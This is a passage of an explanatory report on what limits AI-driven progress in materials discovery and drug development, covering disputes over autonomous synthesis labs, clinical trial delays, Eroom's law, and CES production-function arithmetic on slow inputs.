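Language models now help with synthesis recipes, with uneven results. In *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026), a person and a model each wrote procedures for the same compounds, and researchers carried out both. Both recipes gave pure barium cerium oxide, which forms under a wide range of conditions. A lanthanum nickel oxide was harder, and the person and the model each succeeded only after seeing the earlier results. *Material Discovery Bench*, from the start-up Discovered Materials, tests models on finding heat-conducting insulators for computer chips. All seven ranked models found candidates by calculation, averaging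 between 1.3 and 4 per run, but together they were credited with only one plausible synthesis route. The ranking does not include the newest models.

### Finding out what came out of the furnace

After a synthesis, chemists have to identify the powder, usually by shining X-rays on it and comparing the pattern of peaks with patterns calculated for known and predicted structures. An ordered crystal often gives a few faint peaks that its disordered version lacks, but these almost vanish if the elements being ordered have nearly the same number of electrons. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, had this problem with two alloys containing iron and cobalt, whose atoms differ by one electron. Ordering would have added peaks with at most 0.04 percent of the strongest peak's intensity, so the team could not tell whether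 the alloys were ordered.

Most of the dispute about A-Lab concerns this step. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined the X-ray data for each compound and concluded that A-Lab had made nothing new. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted crystals. In other cases, a mixture of known compounds explained the pattern better, or the software had identified the compound correctly but it had already been reported. Leeman and colleagues argued that the automated analysis looked for signs of the target without properly ruling out known alternatives.

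Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues responded in *Author Correction* in 2026. After reanalysing the patterns by hand, with reviewers checking the work, they confirmed 36 of 40 successes, called four inconclusive, and dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They also explained that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

That gives up the most striking claim, that a robot had discovered dozens of unknown materials in under three weeks. The two groups still disagree about what counts as making a predicted material. Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of the target as a success, because the databases cannot represent disorder. Leeman and colleagues consider it a different material, and usually a known one. Their standard is better for anyone who wants the predicted properties, since the calculations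 describe the ordered crystal. A-Lab is still good evidence that robots can run a long series of solid-state syntheses and learn from the failures.

### How often predicted materials form

Success rates vary so much between experiments that no single figure is useful. Di Gianluca et al. compare their results with those of several other groups, including Gautier et al., Narayan et al., and Prein et al.

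| Test | Compounds tried | Compounds formed | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | The predicted ordered structure, at a composition nobody had reported |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | The predicted compound |
| A-Lab, as corrected | 57 | 36 | The target or a partly disordered version, even if already known |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | The target, though six of the seven were already known |
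| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | An ordered compound of the intended composition, even if already known |

Gautier and colleagues did so well partly because they stayed within one family of compounds that chemists understand, and chose targets far below the hull. Di Gianluca and colleagues took 34 candidates from three public databases. They melted the elements together with an electric arc, a quick and cheap method, and reheated some of the samples for a week. Eight of the compounds formed, two with a different atomic arrangement from the one predicted. Three of the eight were already known, and three were entirely new platinum compounds. Of the other 26 samples, ten were disordered versions of the predicted compound and eleven had separated into several substances.

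Some of these failures came from the databases. Of the 31 targets that appear in more than one database, 14 are listed as stable in one and unstable in another. For two of the compounds, the databases' values differ by about 0.1 electronvolts per atom, more than the predicted margin of stability of any target that formed.

Di Gianluca and colleagues then looked for signs that could have warned them of the failures. They used a program from *Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (Jakob, Reuter and Margraf, 2025) that estimates from a chemical formula how likely a compound is to be disordered. They also calculated whether each crystal would hold together when its atoms vibrate. Eleven targets had a low risk of disorder, passed the vibration test and lay below the hull in one of the databases. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. This is encouraging because the checks take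 little effort, but the team found the rule in these same 34 results, so it needs testing on new compounds. Some of the 26 that failed to form might do so by a slower method than arc melting.

### From a sample to a product

Chemists can know about a compound for decades without measuring the property that makes it useful. They had known about magnesium diboride since the 1950s, but nobody discovered that it is a superconductor until 2001. Cheetham and Seshadri note that most breakthroughs in materials have come from exploring known compounds. If so, predicting more crystals will help only as fast as people can make and measure them.

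Calculated properties can also be wrong for the real solid. According to *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025), most generative models consider only perfect crystals, while defects, deliberate impurities and the arrangement of grains influence or even determine the properties of most useful materials. Some predictions are still roughly right. Microsoft's program MatterGen proposed an oxide of tantalum and chromium to meet a target stiffness, and the sample's stiffness was within 20 percent of the target. But the sample was disordered, and Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that chemists had already made a disordered form of the compound in 1971. *MatterGen* (2023) had acknowledged that the program might generate several ordered versions of the same disordered material.

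Manufacturing a material adds requirements that no crystal database covers. Osmium met every scientific requirement for making ammonia, but there was too little of it. A manufacturer also has to get the same result every time. In *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI*, Sun (2026) writes that making a material reliably a hundred times is often harder than making it once. Published conditions often fail in other laboratories because they depend on one group's furnace and habits. Sun describes Haozhe Wang's laboratory at Duke University, which grows semiconductors only a few atoms thick. Students there expected months of trial and error, but an AI system chose conditions to suit the laboratory's own equipment, and they worked the first time.

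Machines have made some progress in scaling up synthesis. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes Rainbow, a set of robots that ran 3,648 syntheses of light-emitting nanocrystals, tuned their colour and efficiency, and then scaled up the synthesis thirtyfold. High temperatures, complicated processing and many-step fabrication are harder to automate, according to *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026). A-Lab handles its samples in the open, so it could not work with substances that react with air, but *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory for Air-Sensitive Lithium Halide Spinel* (2026) presents a version that works on possible battery materials inside a sealed glovebox.

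### When each field waits for the other

Chemistry and materials research depend on each other. Niobium occurs in ores with tantalum, and the two are so alike that refiners use chemical solvents to separate them. Engineers make the purified niobium into superconducting wire for NMR magnets, which chemists use to identify molecules, including new solvents. Precursors, the starting ingredients for a material, are another example. A-Lab's designers limited it to simple precursors that are stable in air, which sometimes forced it to use routes with very stable by-products. More reactive precursors from chemists could have opened other routes, and some of the resulting materials might have been catalysts for making more precursors. *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* (Smit and Garcia, 2026) likewise argues that predictions become real materials only when researchers combine AI with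 deep chemical insight.

The word "lagging" is hard to apply to chemistry and materials science because it compares a field with the ones that depend on it, and these two depend on each other. If chemists and materials scientists both need a steady supply of each other's latest products, a slowdown in either field eventually slows both, by an amount that depends on how much each relies on the other. Their growth rates may then look similar, and comparing them would not show which field slowed first.

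Looking at where work piles up is more informative than naming a lagging field. In 2026 there are far more predicted crystals than anyone can make, and robots can produce samples faster than software can reliably identify them. Making crystals and identifying samples both belong partly to chemistry and partly to materials science. Calling either field the laggard would also hide how uneven each one is, since the researchers who calculate crystal structures are materials scientists too. Which task is slowest can also change quickly. In 1909 BASF's most obvious problem was the price of osmium. A year later it had a cheap catalyst, and the problem was that its reactors burst.

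## How medicine depends on clinical trial infrastructure

A company with a new drug has to find people willing to take it and doctors able to treat them and record what happens, whereas BASF's chemists could test a catalyst by putting it in a reactor and measuring the gas that came out. Medical researchers depend on clinical trial infrastructure as much as structural biologists depend on microscopes. No single field builds this infrastructure, because hospitals, regulators, manufacturers and statisticians each supply a part.

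### What a trial needs

Companies usually test a drug in three phases. In Phase I, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take it so that doctors can check its safety and see how the body handles it. In Phase II, up to a few hundred patients take it, and researchers look for signs that it works. In Phase III, researchers compare it with a placebo or the usual treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides whether the company may sell it.

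Before a trial begins, someone has to manufacture doses fit for humans. For unusual treatments, this can be the hardest step. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated an infant known as baby KJ with a gene-editing therapy designed for that one child's mutation. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, reports that the scientists know how to treat the next child but cannot easily do so because manufacturing costs too much, partly due to regulation.

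An ethics committee and a regulator must also approve the plan. Each participating hospital or clinic, called a site, signs a contract, trains its staff in the trial's rules and arranges for a pharmacy to handle the drug. The staff search for patients who meet the entry criteria, explain the trial to them and ask for their consent. For months or years afterwards, the staff record test results and side effects in a database, and the company's monitors check the entries against the patients' medical records.

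Doctors and regulators must also accept the trial's measure of benefit. Once they do, later trials in the same disease can reuse it. Early trials of HIV drugs had to wait for patients to become ill or die. In the 1990s researchers showed that the amount of virus in the blood predicted which patients would do so. Once regulators accepted that measure, trials could produce results within months.

### Where a candidate drug waits

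The median time from a drug's first human trial to its approval was ten years in 2025, according to IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drug makers. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article in Applied Clinical Trials by the IQVIA executive Brian O'Dwyer, gives 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024. Because the median varies this much from year to year, one slow year is weak evidence of a trend.

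Finding patients takes up much of that time. Enrolment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. Drug candidates also wait between trials while the company studies the results, decides whether to continue and prepares the next trial. These gaps grew by three months, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). O'Dwyer blames late decisions and teams that are not ready in time. IQVIA sells help with such problems, so it has a commercial interest in that explanation.

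Companies terminated 1,002 industry trials in 2025, while 4,364 finished or reached their main goal, according to Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026). Companies stop trials for many reasons, including weak results and changes of strategy, so only some of these trials ended for lack of patients. But Tomašev and colleagues note that difficulties in recruiting and keeping patients frequently delay trials or end them early. They expect precision medicine to make this worse. A trial of a drug for one genetic subtype of a disease can recruit only patients with that subtype, and several such trials may compete for the same few people.

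Cost estimates vary with what they include. Tomašev and colleagues cite $2.6 billion for each new drug that reaches the market. That figure includes failures and the return investors could have earned elsewhere, so a delay raises the cost even without extra work. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites averages of 10.8 years and $670.8 million for the three trial phases, and a less than 5 percent chance of passing all of them.

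Most candidates fail, and Phase II stops the largest share. The table uses rounded success rates for the industry as a whole.

| Phase | Main question | Share that succeed | Drugs entering for each one that succeeds in Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Is it safe enough to continue? | About 50% | 12 |
| II | Does it seem to work? | About 30% | 6 |
| III | Does it work in a large comparison? | About 55% | 2 |

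### More expensive drugs, despite better tools

*Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), by Jack Scannell and colleagues, measured how many new drugs the FDA approved per billion dollars of industry research spending, adjusted for inflation. The number halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a fall of roughly a hundredfold. The paper called this pattern Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards in reference to Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computer chips steadily improve.

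Over the same period, the tools of drug discovery improved. The number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s, and the cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein fell tenfold from the mid-1990s. Companies adopted these tools, but the cost of developing a new drug kept rising.

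Scannell explains in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the FDA kept approving 20 to 30 drugs a year until around 2010 while spending grew. Approvals have since roughly doubled, and the number per dollar has risen modestly. Part of the rise comes from drugs for rare diseases, each of which helps fewer patients.

Scannell thinks past success is an important cause of the decline. When a drug's patent expires, the drug becomes cheap and works as well as before, so a new drug for the same disease has to compete with it. Generic drugs filled about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now fill more than 90 percent. Companies have therefore moved to diseases that earlier researchers failed to treat, such as advanced Alzheimer's disease, where laboratory tests are poor predictors of what will help patients.

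Teslo, like many others, cites Eroom's law as evidence that slow and costly trials hold medicine back. The law would fit equally well if trials cost so much because most of the drugs tested in them do not work. Failures account for most of the cost of a new drug, and a company could lower that cost by running cheaper trials or by choosing better candidates to test.

### Why a better test can beat a faster one

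Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, built a mathematical model of that choice. Each candidate has a score *R* for how well it would do in patients and a score *Y* for how well it does in a laboratory test, for example in mice. Researchers can measure *Y* for many candidates but learn *R* only for the few that they take into trials. Scannell and Bosley assume that both scores follow a normal distribution, and they call the correlation between them, ρ, the test's predictive validity. The test's ranking of candidates is no better than random at ρ = 0 and matches the ranking by patients' results at ρ = 1.

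A candidate is good if *R* is at least some threshold *r*, and the company takes it forward if *Y* is at least *y*. The share of the chosen candidates that are good is

P(*Y* ≥ *y* and *R* ≥ *r*) / P(*Y* ≥ *y*).

A company that screens more compounds can raise *y* and be choosier. Suppose one candidate in a hundred would work in patients, the test has a correlation of 0.4, and the company takes forward only the top ten-thousandth. The formula then gives each chosen candidate a 21 percent chance of working. If the company screens ten times as many compounds and takes the top hundred-thousandth, the chance rises to 28 percent. If it instead screens the original number using a test with a correlation of 0.5, the chance rises to 34 percent.

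So a small improvement in the test does more than a tenfold increase in screening. Scannell and Bosley found the same over much of the range they examined, although many drug researchers would consider a 0.1 change in a correlation too small to notice. When the correlation is very low, even a thousandfold increase in screening achieves little.

Several weak tests in a row do not make up for the lack of a good one either. In another of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. With a single test whose results correlate at 0.9 with how good the candidates are, a company screens 14 candidates for every good one it finds. With two tests at 0.7 it screens 33, and with three at 0.6 it screens 70. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 of them good, the single test finds about 71 good ones. The three weaker tests find about 14, and the company never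 learns that the other 86 would have worked.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that the most predictive tests fall out of use because they succeed. Animal tests for antibiotics and blood pressure drugs worked so well that bacterial infections and high blood pressure now have good, cheap treatments, and companies have little reason to use those tests again. Poor tests stay in use because the diseases they represent remain untreated. The average quality of the tests in use may therefore have fallen even as the technology improved. This would also explain why approvals recovered after 2010, when genetics made it easier to build good laboratory models of some cancers and rare diseases.

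The explanation is plausible but hard to check. To properly measure how well a test's results correlate with drugs' effects in patients, researchers would have to give patients many drugs that had failed the test, which nobody would allow. Companies also have little incentive to build better tests. They can patent a molecule, but once a trial shows that a new way of treating a disease works, competitors can use that knowledge without having paid for the test that led to it.

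### RECOVERY, a trial that took three months

In March 2020, British hospitals were filling with COVID-19 patients and doctors had no proven treatment. The RECOVERY trial, run from the University of Oxford, compared usual care with several existing drugs, including dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had prescribed for decades. *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* (Knowlson and Torgerson, 2020) reports that recruitment began nine days after the investigators submitted the trial's protocol. By 8 June, 81 days after recruitment began, 175 hospitals had enrolled 11,303 patients.

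The investigators announced the dexamethasone result on 16 June, 89 days after recruitment began. University of Oxford's *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020) compares 2,104 patients given the drug with 4,321 given usual care alone. Dexamethasone cut deaths within 28 days by about a third among patients on ventilators and by a fifth among those receiving only oxygen, but it did not benefit patients who needed neither.

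The trial was fast mainly because the investigators asked very little of each hospital. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* (Buccheri, James and colleagues, 2025) compares the trial's design with that of a conventional one.

| | Conventional trial | RECOVERY |
|---|---|---|
| Entry criteria | Complex, often requiring laboratory results | Simple enough for the treating doctor to judge |
| Consent | Long, complicated form | Three-page leaflet |
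| Staff training | Extensive | 20 minutes of self-directed study |
| Data from the hospital | Detailed forms and long follow-up | One page at entry and one at discharge, death or 28 days |
| Other data | Little use of routine records | Links to more than 40 national datasets |

National Health Service records let the investigators follow patients who moved between hospitals and independently verify deaths. They could add or drop drugs without setting up a separate trial each time. By April 2023 the trial had enrolled more than 48,000 people and produced 13 results that changed medical practice.

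Hospitals in the RECOVERY trial completed enrolment in under three months, compared with an average of 16 months for company trials. They needed no new science to do this, and the investigators had borrowed the approach from ISIS-2, a heart attack trial from the 1980s. RECOVERY could not have taken a new molecule from first human dose to approval in three months. Dexamethasone had already passed its safety tests, pharmacies had it in stock, patients were arriving by the thousand, and the outcome took only 28 days to measure. But the approach does not require a pandemic. In the TASTE trial, Swedish cardiologists used a national heart registry to randomise 7,244 patients in less than three years, with almost no extra paperwork.

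Buccheri and colleagues think that such trials remain uncommon partly because sponsors and regulators interpret the international rules on good clinical practice too strictly. The rules exist to protect patients and keep data reliable, but over time they have led to checks on details that hardly affect either. Firms whose business is running trials may also have little reason to simplify them.

RECOVERY could have enrolled patients faster. Only about 15 percent of the COVID-19 patients in British hospitals joined, and hospitals enrolled anywhere from 3 to 80 percent of their eligible patients. Knowlson and Torgerson estimate that if half of all eligible patients had taken part, enrolment would have finished by 1 April, the result would have come on 9 April, and 2,880 more patients would have survived by mid-July. The 9 April date is too early, because patients who joined on 1 April would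 not have completed 28 days of follow-up until the end of the month. But a result was possible in early May, more than five weeks before the actual one. Trials for some diseases take much longer, and no infrastructure can shorten them, since a trial of whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years has to last ten years.

### How AI-discovered drugs have done

If AI can pick drug candidates that are more likely to work, the same number of trials will yield more working drugs. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports results from an early analysis, published in 2024 by Jayatunga and colleagues with the Boston Consulting Group, in which 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs succeeded in Phase I and 4 of 10 in Phase II. The Phase I rate of 87 percent was far above the industry's usual 40 to 65 percent. In BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm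 Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, the data company PitchBook compares the Phase II rate of 40 percent with an industry average of 29 percent. But with only ten drugs, the true Phase II rate could plausibly be between 12 and 74 percent.

Newer figures show a similar pattern. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares small companies that used AI with similar companies that did not. Over the latest three years, 75 percent of the AI programmes succeeded in Phase I, well above the rate for the others. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few drugs had completed Phase III to compare. Roland's team checked that each programme had used AI. This makes the comparison more reliable than one based on companies' own claims, but it also kept the sample small. Success rates across the industry did not change.

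A likely reason for the difference between phases is that they test different things. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that Phase I mostly tests properties of the molecule, such as its safety and how long it stays in the body, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that do well on these measures. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients. That depends on the biology of the disease, so even a perfectly designed molecule will fail if the target is wrong.

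Even the advantage of AI programmes in Phase I may come partly from taking fewer risks. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection from the chemist Andreas Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on established biology, with chemistry that is less likely to cause safety problems. Roland confirms that the largest group of AI programmes designed molecules for known targets. Conventional laboratories might do just as well if they took equally few risks.

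AI-designed drugs have also failed in the same ways as other drugs. According to *AI in Drug Discovery*, Recursion Pharmaceuticals reported limited efficacy for its drug REC-994, and Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's results suggested the approach would not work well.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the most advanced test of using AI both to choose a drug's target and to design the molecule. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scars build up in the lungs for no known reason. The drug blocks its target, a protein called TNIK. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies* puts the time from choosing the target to Phase I, which began in 2022, at about 30 months. *AI in Drug Discovery* says that stage commonly takes three to six years.

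The Phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. It measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, which normally declines in this disease. After twelve weeks, patients who took 60 milligrams once a day had gained an average of 98.4 millilitres, while those on placebo had lost 20.3. This is encouraging, but the trial had four groups, so each average comes from fewer than twenty people. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that usually progresses over years.

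Insilico Medicine announced in September 2026 that it had begun a Phase 3 trial (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*). The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well, which would put it in 2029 or 2030, seven or eight years after the drug entered Phase 1. AI may have saved between six months and three and a half years before the first human dose, but the wait between the first Phase 2a results, in 2024, and the first Phase 3 patient alone took about two years.

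### Will trials limit medicine more as AI improves?

Teslo, who writes about clinical trial policy, expects trials and regulation to hold medicine back more than ever in the age of AI. By Teslo's estimate, trials take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug. Spending on faster laboratory research doesn't reduce either figure, so as the laboratory stages get quicker, trials account for a larger share of the total time and cost. One of Teslo's examples is Adaptimmune, which brought two treatments for rare cancers to market and then struggled to survive because of what they had cost to develop.

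China is another example. Teslo notes that Chinese companies had no share of big Western drug makers' licensing deals a decade ago and now account for more than half, and treats this as a natural experiment in the value of faster trials. But China also gained investment and many experienced scientists in those years, so faster trials cannot explain all of this growth. Licensing deals also reflect what buyers expect of a drug, and many of these drugs have not yet been shown to work in Phase III trials.

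If AI supplies better drug candidates, trials could be smaller, because the number of patients required falls with the square of the effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients to show that it works. A higher success rate would also reduce the number of trials. At the rates in the table above, twelve drugs enter Phase I and six enter Phase II for each final success. Raising success in Phase I from 50 to 75 percent cuts the Phase I number to eight but leaves the Phase II number at six. Raising success in Phase II from 30 to 45 percent instead cuts the Phase I number to eight and the Phase II number to four.

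So far AI has helped mainly in Phase I. In a model of drug development that David Shaywitz built with Bender, Scannell and others, better success around Phase II had the greatest effect on productivity (*AI in Drug R&D*, Timmerman Report, 2026). Yet much AI work is on finding molecules that bind to a target, where data are plentiful. Shaywitz argues that protein structure prediction was unusually favourable because there were decades of reliable measurements to learn from, and that few questions about patients have comparable data.

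Teslo answers that such data come from trials, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to. If more small, early trials in people gave researchers the results they need to build better predictive tests, faster trials would also help them choose better candidates. Scannell and Bosley similarly note that in the 1950s and 1960s, doctors tried relatively few drugs but observed the effects directly in patients. Many of those experiments would be unacceptable today, so researchers can still test only a limited number of drugs safely in willing people.

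AI could also speed up the trials themselves by finding patients. In KFF's *Bench to Bedside at AI Speed* (2026), the cardiologist A.J. Blood, who also heads a start-up that sells AI tools for research and patient care, discusses RECTIFIER, a program that searches medical records for people who meet a trial's criteria. In a randomised comparison in Boston, published in 2025, staff who used RECTIFIER enrolled 35 patients in a heart failure trial, while staff who searched by hand enrolled 19. Each group had about 2,200 candidates. Saram Consulting's *Four Points of Accuracy, Fifty Points of Marketing* (2026) is more sceptical, and regards a rise in accuracy from 71.5 to 76.1 percent in a test on old patient charts as the best randomised evidence for AI in trials. That seems too harsh given the Boston result, although one heart failure trial is limited evidence.

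Patient matching works best where suitable patients exist but nobody has asked them to join a trial, as at the hospitals that enrolled 3 percent of their eligible patients in RECOVERY. It helps much less when a rare disease has few patients and they are already in trials, or when a clinic has no nurse free to see trial participants.

Teslo wants regulatory reform, but this answers the prediction only if the reform actually happens. An employee of an AI company told Teslo that AI would soon be persuasive enough to overcome political obstacles. Teslo doubts this and compares medicine with housing, where homes cost more than ever even though builders have had better technology for decades. Still, the IQVIA Institute reports that regulators in several countries are trying to speed up development. An international council has also been revising the rules on good clinical practice, though Buccheri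 and colleagues were unsure how much paperwork the new version would remove.

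## How a slow input limits a fast field: the arithmetic

If AI supplies better drug candidates while trials stay slow, the gain depends on how far good candidates can make up for a shortage of trials. Economists calculate such effects with a production function, a formula that predicts output from any combination of inputs. For this problem, they usually choose one with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES).

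Take a research field that combines reasoning with laboratory work, meaning everything an experiment uses up, such as instrument time and materials. In the CES function, its output is

Y = [sR^p + (1 − s)M^p]^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is the rate at which the field produces results, R is the effective amount of reasoning, and M is the amount of laboratory work. Each is measured as a multiple of its present level, so all three start at 1. The weight s is reasoning's share of present costs, σ is the elasticity of substitution, and p is only shorthand. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) divide the whole economy in a similar way, because AI improves at the speed of computer science while physical capital and labour do not.

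Suppose reasoning makes up 60 percent of the cost and AI makes it 100 times more productive, while laboratory work stays the same.

- If σ is 1, the function becomes Y = R^s × M^(1 − s). Output rises to 100^0.6, or about 15.8 times its old level.
- If σ is 0.5, p is −1. Output rises to 1/(0.6/100 + 0.4), or 2.46 times its old level.
- If σ is 0, output equals the smaller of R and M. That is still 1, so the field gains nothing.

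At an elasticity of 0.5, most of the gain comes early. Making reasoning ten times more productive raises output to 2.17, and another tenfold increase adds only 0.29.

### The ceiling

When σ is below 1, p is negative, so R^p shrinks towards zero as R grows. Only the laboratory term remains, and output approaches

M × [1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ)).

In the example with σ at 0.5, the ceiling is 1/0.4, or 2.5. *The Novelty Bottleneck* gets its tenfold limit on research from the same arithmetic.

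The ceiling rises steeply with the elasticity σ, from about 1.5 at σ = 0.3 to 8.5 at 0.7 and 3,800 at 0.9. At 0.9, making reasoning 100 times more productive raises output only about twelvefold, so the ceiling is too far away to matter. Showing that two inputs are complements therefore does not show that one will soon cap the other.

M multiplies the whole expression, so doubling the amount of laboratory work doubles the ceiling. The ceiling stays fixed only while the amount of laboratory work does. If reasoning improves by 20 percent a year and laboratory work by 2 percent, output at an elasticity of 0.5 grows by about 12 percent in the first year, less than 6 percent ten years later and less than 3 percent ten years after that. Growth keeps falling towards 2 percent but never stops. Output can still rise a lot when one input improves much faster than the other. If reasoning became 100 times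 more productive and laboratory work 25 times, the upper figures from Hebenstreit and colleagues, output in the example would rise about 45-fold.

### When research feeds on its own results

The calculation so far leaves out that discoveries affect later research. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, put the CES function inside a model of how an economy produces ideas. (The two Joneses are Benjamin and Charles, and both have since written further papers on the subject.) Research consists of many tasks that complement one another. Machines do some of them and people do the rest. The rate of new ideas is

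dA/dt = A^φ × (combined output of all the research tasks),

where A is the stock of ideas and φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, past discoveries help. If it is negative, researchers have already found the easy ideas and each new one takes more work.

As the economy grows, machines become plentiful relative to researchers. The people then limit the whole process, and the combined output of the tasks becomes proportional to

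S / n^(1/(1 − σ)),

where S is the number of researchers and n is the share of tasks that still need them. At an elasticity of 0.5 this is S/n². Halving n therefore quadruples the output of research. Researchers can spend twice as long on each remaining task, and only half as many tasks hold up the work.

In the first example, AI got better at a fixed set of tasks and soon reached a limit. Here machines take over new tasks, which raises the limit. If φ is below 1, a single burst of automation leaves the economy with more ideas than it would otherwise have had, but growth eventually returns to its old rate.

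Continuous automation raises the growth rate for good. If machines take over a fraction κ of the remaining human tasks each year, ideas grow in the long run at a rate of

[growth in researchers + κ/(1 − σ)] / (1 − φ).

For example, suppose φ is −2, σ is 0.5, and the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year. Without automation, the stock of ideas grows by a third of a percent a year. If machines take over 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the stock grows by about 1.7 percent a year.

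If machines can do every research task, the number of people no longer limits research, because the economy can keep building machines from its own output. If φ is also above zero, income in the model becomes infinite in a finite time. With an elasticity below 1, this cannot happen while a fixed share of the tasks still needs people.

The scarce input in this model is always human labour. Aghion and colleagues assume that an economy accumulates machines as it grows, which suits computers better than particle accelerators. A field short of beam time, or of patients with a rare disease, could automate all its human tasks and still have a slow input.

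### A research team with a fixed budget

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, looks at a single team or institute instead of the whole economy. The team has a fixed budget and can move money between tasks, so as reasoning gets cheaper, it can spend the savings on laboratory work.

This raises the ceiling. In the 60 percent example, the team originally spends 40 percent of its budget on laboratory work. Once reasoning costs almost nothing, the team can spend its entire budget on laboratory work and buy 2.5 times as much. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling rises from 2.5 to 2.5 × 2.5, or 6.25. In general, the exponent in the ceiling formula changes from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ).

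The table shows both versions of the example. The columns headed "×100" give output when reasoning is 100 times more productive.

| σ | Laboratory work fixed, ×100 | Laboratory work fixed, ceiling | Budget can move, ×100 | Budget can move, ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 6.25 |
| 0.7 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 21 |
| 1 | 15.8 | None | 15.8 | None |

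Which columns apply depends on whether money can buy more of the slow input. A single laboratory can usually buy more reagents without affecting their price. But if every structural biologist tries to buy more time on the same microscopes, the price or the queue grows before the supply does. Until someone builds more microscopes, the columns for fixed laboratory work are more accurate. Jones holds prices constant, so the results describe one team better than they describe a whole field.

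Jones's own figures start from wages, which account for about two thirds of research spending in the US and other rich countries. The other third pays for machines, buildings and materials. If σ is 0.5, infinite productivity in all of these would make research 2.25 times faster. But AI cannot replace a centrifuge or a building. If AI covers only half of this third, even infinitely capable AI would make research just 1.44 times faster.

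Taking over human tasks matters far more. If infinitely productive machines also did a quarter of what researchers now do, research would go 4 times faster. If they did 90 percent, it would go 225 times faster. For a tenfold speed-up, machines must take over at least about half of the human tasks, no matter how good they are at the tasks they already do. Above that share, the more tasks they take over, the less their productivity has to rise. At 60 percent of human tasks, machines must become about 100 times more productive for a tenfold speed-up, while at 80 percent about 10 times is enough.

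Jones therefore expects the effects of AI to vary widely between fields. In pure mathematics, where nearly every task is cognitive, a very capable AI could speed up progress enormously. In drug development or particle physics, experiments make up a large share of the tasks, so the gain may be modest. The fields themselves may also be complements, in which case the slower fields would further limit overall progress.

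### Unlimited software and a slightly richer economy

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) apply the same ceiling formula to the US economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They ask what would happen if machines could do, with infinite productivity, everything that software now does. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US output. The economy would be about 2 percent richer at an elasticity of 0.5, and less than 1 percent richer at 0.3, the value they prefer.

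They then suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy. At an elasticity of 0.3, the formula gives a gain of about 19 percent (the paper rounds it to 18). A separate article by Charles Jones also gives 19 percent, but for AI that replaces half of all inputs, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). The two results match only because the article's figure implies a lower elasticity, 0.2. Once AI covers much of the work, small differences in elasticity change the gain a great deal. With half of all inputs replaced, an elasticity of 0.3 would give a gain of 35 percent, and 0.5 would double the economy.

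Jones and Tonetti support their choice of 0.3 for σ with estimates of how easily firms replace labour with capital. A review of many studies found an average of 0.3, while newer estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. These figures should be upper limits for σ, because firms can also respond to higher wages by automating whole tasks. Spending on computers also suggests that σ is low. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, that share should have risen as computing got cheaper.

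### How much growth came from automation

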